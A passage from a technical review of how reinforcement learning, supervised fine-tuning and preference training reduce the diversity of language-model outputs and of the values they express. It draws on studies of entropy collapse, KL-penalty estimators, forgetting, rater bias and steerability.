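where η is the learning rate and Cov is the covariance over the model's own responses. Entropy tends to fall when likely responses are also the good ones. In the three-answer example the covariance is about +0.017, so entropy falls. If only the answer at 0.1 were correct, the covariance would be about −0.019 and entropy would rise. During a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance stayed positive and followed the entropy loss closely.

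Some of this loss is what developers want. Deleting the wrong answer from the example and keeping the other two in the same proportion lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.45. Losing the rarer correct answer as well lowers it to zero. Developers can't tell from an entropy curve alone which of these has happened.

The covariance also doesn't fully explain changes in entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports changes that contradict the predicted link between reward and probability, and points to clipping as an explanation. Many RL algorithms use clipping to ignore further changes to a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the model sampled it. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 on one batch, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement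 Learning* (2025), the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, so developers can change a model's diversity by adjusting these limits, which are meant to keep training stable.

Cui and colleagues proposed two fixes that act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov drops some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises the model for changing their probabilities. The *Recipe* page of verl, an open-source training library, lists average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes a later method meant to keep entropy above a lower bound when there are few training examples.

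*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of many RL runs, reports more mixed results. Clip-Cov slowed entropy collapse but did not always prevent it, and one run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated. In other runs, low entropy was productive. The account recommends reading entropy alongside validation results, which seems right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse went with worse calibration, which is a reason not to ignore entropy.

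### What the KL penalty does in real software

Developers often weaken the KL penalty or leave it out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that doing so can improve performance in domains such as mathematics. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when the only reward came at the end, GRPO without a penalty got worse over training. But the penalty in those experiments measured distance from the version of the model that had produced the latest samples. Such a penalty steadies each update but doesn't tie the model to its original distribution, so the model can still drift far from it over many updates.

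When developers do keep a penalty to the reference model, the software cannot sum over all responses, so it estimates the reverse KL from samples. The mismatch between formula and software that GX-Chen and colleagues noted arises here. Two common estimators are

K1 = log(q/p_ref)

K3 = p_ref/q − 1 − log(p_ref/q)

Both estimators equal the reverse KL when averaged over the model's responses, and K3 is usually less noisy. But training requires the gradient of the KL, and changing the model changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model gives that response. If developers add an estimator directly to the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the log-ratios.

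*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the average gradient that each KL estimator produces when used in the loss. K1's average gradient is zero, so the penalty only adds noise. K3's is the gradient of KL(p_ref‖q), the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". K2, half the squared log-ratio, is a biased estimate of the KL but gives the correct gradient.

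Developers can instead treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward, in which case K1 gives the right gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the options in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and position | What its average gradient follows | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, with the best accuracy |
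| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | A biased version of reverse KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, with lower accuracy |

GRPO popularised the last option. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) moved the penalty from the reward into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. If K3 is applied to whole responses, the optimum changes from the tilted target to the forward-penalty optimum of the previous section, which keeps more of the penalised responses. Usually, though, K3 is applied token by token. It then sums forward KLs along text that the current model has written, and Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient does not match that of any standard divergence between whole responses.

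A forward penalty estimated from the current model's samples doesn't reliably restore lost responses. Suppose the reference model gives view B 39% of the time and the current model gives it once in a million. When B does appear, the ratio p_ref/q gives it a weight of 390,000, but a run with far fewer than a million samples will probably never draw it. The penalty is mass-covering on average, but in most runs its estimate won't reflect the loss of B.

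*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects K3 so that its gradient is unbiased, even when samples come from a slightly older version of the model, as is common in large training runs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that K1, K2 and K3 all give biased gradients on such samples if developers do not reweight them.

### Four training methods and the divergences they resemble

Lambert associates SFT with forward KL and RL with reverse KL, which is a reasonable first approximation. The table extends the comparison to DPO and on-policy distillation.

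| Method | What it learns from | Divergence it resembles | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed demonstrations | Forward KL to the demonstrations | It covers only what the demonstrations contain |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses | Forward KL to the preference labels | It leaves responses outside the pairs largely undetermined |
| On-policy RL | The model's own responses and their rewards | Reverse KL to the tilted target | It requires a correctly implemented penalty, and unsampled responses get no direct signal |
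| On-policy distillation | The model's own responses and a teacher's token probabilities | Reverse KL to the teacher | Text that the student never writes gets no direct signal |

DPO is neither clearly mode-seeking nor clearly mode-covering. It rearranges the formula for the tilted target so that β log(q/p_ref) stands in for the reward, then adjusts the model until these implied rewards predict which response people preferred. This is maximum likelihood, so it minimizes a forward KL, but over preference labels rather than responses. With unlimited data covering every response, its optimum would be the tilted target. With a finite set of pairs, the loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the two responses in each pair, so both can become less likely while a response that appears in no pair becomes more likely. However, DPO can train against a rare harmful response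 if developers include it as the rejected response in a pair.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's token probabilities give the student far more feedback than a single reward per response, and a diverse teacher gives it a diverse target. The direction of the KL still affects how the student approaches that target, because only forward KL quickly restores probability the student has lost. Suppose that at some position the teacher gives a token probability 0.39 and the student gives it 10^-8. Under forward KL, the token's logit moves by 0.39 times the learning rate. Under reverse KL, the step is again proportional to the student's probability q, so the logit moves by less than a millionth of the learning rate.

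### Why on-policy RL forgets less

Two studies from 2025 found that RL preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT does, the opposite of what one might expect if reverse KL drops modes.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tasks, which included two safety datasets, by 38.5 points on average.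 GRPO raised the score on the trained task by 14.6 points with no loss on the others.

Both groups attribute the difference to on-policy data. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty had little effect, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from wrong answers was responsible. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, an offline method that also used wrong answers, behaved like SFT.

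Shenfeld and colleagues propose that RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it finds a solution close to the original model. They measured closeness by KL(base‖tuned) on the new task, which predicted forgetting well in a toy image task (R² = 0.96) and moderately well in language models (R² = 0.71). In the toy task, they could also calculate the correct labelling closest to the original model. SFT on that labelling caused even less forgetting than RL, so forgetting depended more on what the model learned than on which algorithm was used to train it.

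They also offer a proof that policy-gradient training converges to the optimal model closest to the original. In the three-answer example, that would be the filtered model, which keeps the correct answers in a ratio of 5 to 1. The calculation above showed that ordinary softmax steps do not end there. The proof describes training as alternating projections, each of which finds the nearest distribution of a given kind, and small gradient steps only approximate these projections. RL may stay closer to the original model than SFT does and still not reach the closest optimal model.

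Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. One of their SFT variants is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, because it trained only on the original model's own correct answers, which are samples from the filtered model, and still caused severe forgetting. The model probably fitted those particular samples too closely instead of learning the distribution they came from. When they generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

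They illustrate the role of modes with bell curves. The target has an old mode and a new one. If the learner is a single curve, it has to leave the old mode to reach the new one, and it loses slightly more of the old mode's area under reverse KL (0.70) than under forward KL (0.64). If the learner already has two curves, reverse KL moves the spare curve to the new mode and leaves the other largely unchanged, while forward KL loses 0.12 of the old mode's area. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new mode was far away. Still, a language model with many existing abilities is more like the learner with a spare curve.

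Forgetting also differs from loss of diversity. Benchmarks for forgetting test whether a model can still do other tasks, while the policy-gradient example concerns alternative answers to the same prompt. RL on mathematics could reduce a model's solutions to a single method while leaving its general knowledge and safety training nearly intact. The limited change that preserves those abilities also preserves harmful responses too rare to appear among the training samples.

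## Which training stages and data remove diversity

Much of the best-documented loss of diversity happened in models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, or never were. Reinforcement learning is also an obvious possible cause when a post-trained model repeats itself, because on-policy sampling favours responses that are already common.

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), janus reported the most famous case of lost diversity. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to the question "are bugs real?", and it strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. The post's original title blamed RLHF, but several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model and had instead fine-tuned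 it on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT.

A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The newer model did not share the preference for 97, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the two post-trained models. The evidence is thin because OpenAI had not published the training data. Some of the highly rated samples used for SFT may have come from RLHF models, in which case SFT could have copied a lack of variety that RLHF produced. A commenter added that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story reaches the same ending, such as a wedding party.

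The behaviour has persisted. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the log-probability of the favoured option exceeded that of an alternative by more than 14, making it over a million times as likely. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1 in its favour.

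### Measuring diversity

The commenter's objection matters for every later study because measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured diversity after each step of a controlled fine-tuning pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs differently.

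*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of training stages so far. It uses four measures, each computed on a set of 16 responses to the same prompt.

| Measure | Calculation | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| EAD (wording) | Number of distinct sequences of one to five tokens, divided by the number expected for that much text | Higher means more varied wording |
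| SBERT distance (meaning) | One minus the average cosine similarity between vectors that represent the responses | 0 means the same meaning, 1 means unrelated |
| NLI diversity (logic) | One minus the average of P(entailment) − P(contradiction) over pairs, as estimated by a classifier | 0 means the responses imply one another, above 1 means they tend to contradict one another |
| Vendi Score (number of modes) | Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, after dividing the matrix by 16 | From 1 (identical) to 16 (all unrelated) |

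When responses fall into groups that are identical inside and unrelated to each other, the Vendi Score equals the exponential of the entropy of the group shares. In the till example, the original distribution of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 scores 2.05. Model 1, which nearly lost view B, scores 1.12. Model 3, which kept both views and made blackmail a hundred times rarer, scores 1.96. The score therefore falls sharply when a common view is lost but hardly changes when a rare harmful response almost disappears. The same is true of any average over pairs of responses, so these measures are useful for studying legitimate variety but nearly useless for finding rare dangers.

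### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers released the weights from each stage of training. They tested the checkpoints on 15 tasks at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before scoring the answers.

The checkpoints form three lines. The Think line began with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and then RLVR. The Instruct line used the same three methods, but its SFT data came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning traces. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in SBERT distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over all tasks.

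| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning did the least to reduce diversity in all three lines, and it slightly increased diversity in the Think line. The Instruct figures need care because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT had cut that model's diversity to 38% of the base level. Measured from there, the second round of SFT raised diversity by 24 points, to 62%.

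In some cases, reinforcement learning (RL) removed much more diversity than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) followed a model from another family, the older OLMo-2-7B, through SFT, DPO and RLVR and found that diversity fell at every stage, on two sets of prompts.

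The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't establish that RL could have produced a model as good as Think without the narrowing. The RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. In creative writing, judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training barely changed these models, so it is unsurprising that they kept most of their diversity.

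Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the breadth of the SFT data. This is plausible, but the lines also differ in their starting models, preference pairs and response format, and nobody varied these one at a time. The comparison does show that none of SFT, DPO and RL has a fixed effect on diversity. DPO usually lowered diversity, for example, but it raised the Instruct model's diversity score on GSM8K from 0.105 to 0.141.

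They also made the Think models answer directly, to test whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. They report in the abstract that this did not change diversity, which is true for most tasks but not for summarisation. On Reddit posts, the finished Think model's diversity score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news articles. Summary quality fell sharply without reasoning, so at least some of the recovered diversity probably came from bad summaries.

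A toy experiment in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* gives another reason not to single out RL. The model chose among 100 actions, with two equally rewarded regions. GRPO kept both regions with any KL penalty above zero. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that has been shown one of the model's own correct answers. At every β, this method converged on whichever region the base model slightly favoured, because that region supplied more of the correct answers.

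### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Training can make a model's responses less diverse by removing errors, which is desirable, or by narrowing the range of correct answers. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues calculated SBERT distance over all 16 responses and then over only the correct ones. If the drop in diversity disappears in the second calculation, training mostly removed errors, but if it remains, training also narrowed the range of correct answers.

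The split varied widely by task. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, 83% of the drop remained among correct responses. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of Python problems (MBPP) and under 10% for another (HumanEval). These percentages are approximate because the second calculation requires at least two correct responses to a prompt, so a weaker model is scored on fewer prompts, probably the easier ones.

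Losing diversity can reduce the benefit of majority voting. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse. When a model's most common answer is wrong, concentrating probability on it makes the model give that wrong answer more often.

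Value-laden questions have no answer key, so this method cannot distinguish good narrowing from bad on them. On PRISM, a set of prompts from a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries, SBERT distance fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct lines. On WildBench, the other benchmark in this category, it fell by 48% and 65% respectively. The RL-Zero models kept 90% to 98% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, but most of them had been rewarded only for mathematics, code or following instructions, so little in their training rewarded changing how they answered questions about values.

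On PRISM, the logical measure fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct, so Think's responses still tended to contradict one another even though their overall content had become much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Think still expressed several positions or was just inconsistent. Their measures also do not identify which perspectives disappeared. A model could have lost a minority view entirely, or it could be giving the same range of views in a more uniform style.

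### Why supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model

SFT's forward KL objective is usually called mass-covering, but it covers only the answers in the demonstrations. If every demonstration for the till question advises reporting the colleague, view B loses probability as completely as it would under any mode-seeking objective. Demonstration sets often contain just one response per prompt, so a model can learn that several answers are acceptable only by generalising from other prompts.

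Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They first compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". To measure variety, they had another model label eight attributes of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name, and calculated the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories. Among the instruction-tuned versions, larger models wrote less varied stories, an effect that NoveltyBench had reported earlier. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap between base and instruction-tuned models but did not close it.

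The released models had been through several kinds of post-training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT. Springer and colleagues also pretrained and fine-tuned their own models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters. The better a model fitted the SFT data, the less diverse its stories were, and adding more SFT examples reduced diversity further. This could explain the effect of size, since larger models fit their data more closely. However, the trend with size was less regular in these models, with SFT lowering entropy by 1.38 in the smallest, 1.83 in the middle one and 1.68 in the largest.

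Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed the variety of the data and kept the amount fixed. They built sets of about 200,000 short stories whose topics were spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 possibilities, and fine-tuned a model on each. The variety of the model's topics followed the variety of the data, and so did the variety of its characters in a parallel test. The method and the loss were the same throughout, so the data must have caused the difference. (Springer and colleagues also propose a training method, based on annotations, that weakens this dependence.)

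*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that training on broad data makes a model more diverse, whereas narrow data make it less so. The paper measures concentration by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same, and compares the model's C with the target's. For distributions over a few options, C is the sum of the squared probabilities. The till distribution, the target here, has C = 0.51. Model 1 has C = 0.96, which is 1.9 times the target's. Model 2, which recommends blackmail three times in ten, has a C only 0.66 times the target's, so it is more diverse than the target.

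They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, some models started above 1 and others below, and they moved towards it. Springer and colleagues found that more SFT data made models less diverse, while Skobelev and colleagues found that it usually made them more diverse. These results are consistent because SFT moves a model towards the diversity of its data, whether the model starts out more or less diverse than the data.

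A theorem supports this. For any target p and model q,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

so a model with a low enough forward KL must have nearly the right amount of diversity. With little data, it may not get that close. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and a model sees one person's answer and fits it perfectly. Half of all models trained in this way will always give the first answer and half will always give the second. Their average is correct, but each one has collapsed. Skobelev and colleagues show that such random errors always push towards concentration, although the influence of the starting model can outweigh them.

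Like the KL divergences, the collision probability does not measure harm, so a model that swapped the probabilities of view B and blackmail would still have a ratio of exactly 1.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

Preference training adds a different source of narrowness. In the tilted target, two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good responses rarely get equal rewards, because people prefer text that feels familiar and is easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and model it by adding a term to the reward:

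r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the tilted target gives

p_β(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any α above zero raises the exponent on the reference probability above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When α equals β, the equivalent temperature is 0.5. If the three till responses were single responses of equal quality, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 would make view A 114 times as likely as view B. The bias makes unusual responses rarer whether they are harmful or original, and it would favour a harmful response that was typical of the base model.

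To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to rate the response that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula above, because they are based on the log-probability per token and the formula uses that of the whole response. Correctness is also only one part of quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the estimated bias may be good judgement by the raters.

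Developers increasingly use models as judges, which could create a feedback loop in which narrower models prefer ever more predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) is somewhat reassuring because it found that post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge.

Typicality bias cannot have directly caused the 62-point loss in the Think line, because that loss came before any preference training on Olmo itself. The bias might have entered through a teacher such as R1, which DeepSeek trained partly on preference rewards. The 23-point loss during DPO in the Instruct line is a more plausible place to look for its effect, but nobody has rerun that stage with the bias removed.

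Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the lost diversity can be recovered. When they asked models for five responses with a probability for each, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary request, and in one test this recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off reasoning. For many prompts, post-training seems to have made alternative responses very unlikely by default without removing them from the model.

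### Pooling raters who disagree

Even raters who don't favor familiar text could produce a narrow model if they disagreed with one another. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. If 60% of raters prefer view A and 40% prefer view B, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The tilted target then multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5^(1/β). This factor is 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1. Starting from the till distribution, a β of 0.1 would reduce view B to about 1% of the advice given, although 40% of raters preferred it.

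A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can also score the majority's first choice below another response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) both explain that pooled comparisons rank responses as the Borda count, a voting rule, does. A response's Borda score is the chance that a rater prefers it to another response drawn at random. Suppose that 55% of raters rank reporting the colleague first, talking to them second and doing nothing last, while 45% rank talking first, doing nothing second and reporting last. A majority prefers reporting to each alternative, but reporting wins only 55% of its comparisons, while talking wins 72.5% because everyone prefers it to doing nothing. The reward model therefore scores talking highest, and with a small β the model nearly always recommends it.

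More data would not help here, because even a perfect estimate of the pooled preferences yields a single ranking. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues against treating disagreement among raters as noise when several answers are valid. It also warns that even methods designed to account for diverse raters can end up selecting one answer for everyone.

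## How post-training narrows the values a model expresses

A chatbot that always advises reporting the colleague may still be able to argue for talking to them first if asked, or it may have lost that ability. Repeating the plain question cannot distinguish the two cases, but many diversity studies use only that method, including the Olmo study in its tests on value-laden prompts. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separately measured default collapse and steerability. Default collapse is the concentration of a model's responses on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, and steerability is the model's ability to enact a requested perspective faithfully.

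### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism or collectivism, avoidance of uncertainty, competition or care, long-term or short-term orientation, and indulgence or restraint. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Both answers are reasonable, so a model that can no longer give one of them has lost a legitimate answer.

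For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of twelve runs per model and setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They trained on 1,417 of the questions and tested on 1,536, including every question on work and family, so neither topic appeared in training.

A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action both when told to follow one side and when told to follow the other. A model that ignores instructions and always picks the same side therefore scores zero, even though its choice matches half of them. For free-form answers, a judge model rated the stance from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the trained side (for the default) or the requested side (for steerability). The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1. Its last column covers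 a later experiment that further trained the collapsed models on recognising each side.

| | Before training | After SFT toward one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side is the default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (1–7) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steerability (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

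The starting values are 50% and 4.00 because they average over both sides of each dimension, even though the original model leaned one way on most of them. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The results on work and family were almost the same as on the topics seen in training, so the models had learned to favour a side wherever the issue arose, not just on the training questions.

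Training reduced steerability much less in free-form answers. When asked to take the side opposed to their training, models still scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 but on the requested side of the midpoint. Models that almost never selected the opposing action from a list, the format used in training, could still argue for it in their own words.

DPO gave the clearest evidence that a narrow default and a loss of steerability can come apart. The trained side became the default almost everywhere at every β. At β = 2, steerability nevertheless stayed above 80%, while at β = 0.05 it fell below 25%. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty multiplier, so their own figures are 0.5 and 20.)

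The RLHF results are harder to interpret. As the penalty weakened from β = 0.2 to 0.05 to 0.001, the share of questions on which the trained side was the default rose from 52% to 69% to 92%. In multiple choice, a smaller β also made steerability fall faster. But free-form steerability ended lower with β = 0.1 (4.3) than with β = 0.001 (5.4), although a stronger penalty would be expected to protect it. This is probably because the penalty covered only the relative probabilities of the two offered actions and did not constrain the rest of the model's behaviour. At β = 0.1, the final models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters. Dierking and colleagues also calculated the reward exactly over both actions, which leaves out the sampling effects that narrow a model in ordinary RLHF. They ran each configuration once, so small differences between settings may be noise.

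### Failing to recognise a view or declining to express it

A model might fail to give the opposing answer because it can't tell which answer that is, or because it can tell but gives the other one. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues showed the model a description of one side and asked which of two actions expressed it. A question passed if the model answered correctly for both sides. Recognition fell from 76% to 11%, almost matching the decline in steerability, and most questions that failed on steering also failed on recognition. They conclude that most of the loss in steerability comes from the model's inability to recognize the opposing answer, and a small share from its refusal to give it.

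This conclusion seems too strong. A model that had learned to choose the trained side's action regardless of the prompt would also fail the recognition test, because the other action is the right answer for one of the two descriptions. The final SFT models came close to behaving this way. Their free-form answers also suggest that they retained some information about what the opposing side would recommend.

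A replication with survey data weakens the link further. Dierking and colleagues took 719 political questions on which clear majorities of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagreed, and trained Llama-3.1 toward each group. After training, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Before training, the model must have been steerable but failed the recognition test on at least a third of the questions, so passing the test can't be a precondition for steering.

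In a more informative recovery experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed CDEval models only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt a view. Within a few updates, recognition and steerability both passed 90%, while the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. This fast recovery suggests that SFT had made the opposing view hard to elicit but had not erased it. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so part of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks.

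The recovery also had costs and exceptions. In the run trained toward short-term orientation, the model still defaulted to the trained side on only 35% of questions. On average, only 87% of free-form answers were usable, and in the worst run only 21% were. Steerability on the political survey questions recovered to 66%, still well above its original level.

### From a majority of raters to near-unanimity

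Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one side of a disagreement. Training on ratings from a nearly evenly divided group can have a similar effect, because the tilted target magnifies the small reward gap that a slight majority produces. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. In its opening example, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. At β = 0.01, the tilted target favors the majority's response by odds of about 55 to 1, even if the reference model gave both responses equal probability.

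Dierking and colleagues tested majority amplification by reversing the preferred action on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. At β = 0.001, the majority's preferred action became the default on 93% of held-out questions with a 75–25 majority, about the same as with unanimous raters (92%). With a 55–45 majority, it became the default on only 70%.

The reward models help to explain both figures. Each training question had one label, and its text gave no sign of whether the researchers had reversed that label, so the reward model learned the general leaning and applied it across questions. On average across the published figures, the 75–25 reward models scored the majority's action higher on about 96% of held-out questions. The 55–45 models did so on about two thirds, with median gaps of 0.01 or less. At this β, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds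 of the higher-scored action by about 22,000. The target distribution therefore put nearly all its probability on one action for many individual questions, and the minority's action remained likely mainly where the reward model happened to score it higher.

Real disagreement is less random than this. If a minority's objections cluster on recognisable questions, a reward model can learn which questions those are, and the trained model would then give the minority's answer to them. It would still tend to give a single answer to each question, though.

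### The stances in ordinary training data

A majority of raters can shift a model's values only if the responses they compare express different values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that the preferred and rejected responses in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. To learn when in training a model acquires its stances, they post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested saved checkpoints on 550 questions about 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the free-form answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

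Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set most of the stances early. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, the supportive share rose by 15 points and the neutral share barely moved. These shifts match the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's developers set out to teach values. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the responses and tended to avoid taking sides.

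Preference training on UltraFeedback had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, which fits most of their figures, but on climate change the supportive share rose by 20 points under PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 under SimPO. When they trained on generated preference pairs whose responses took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points in Llama-3-3B, while PPO hardly changed it. They attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a smaller β, which weakens that penalty, did allow larger shifts.

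It is hard to say whether a shift toward neutral answers increases or reduces diversity. A neutral answer may present both sides of the immigration debate, and so contain more perspectives than a partisan one, or it may avoid the question. The three labels do not distinguish these two cases.

### Comparing models with human opinion

Surveys record how often people give each answer, which the diversity studies did not. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and recorded the probability of each answer letter. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically assigned one option a probability above 0.99. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerated Democratic opinion, and its answers were further from the general population's than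 the base model's were. Asking the models for a particular group's views made their answers slightly more representative of that group. The improvement was similar for most groups, so the models still represented some groups much better than others.

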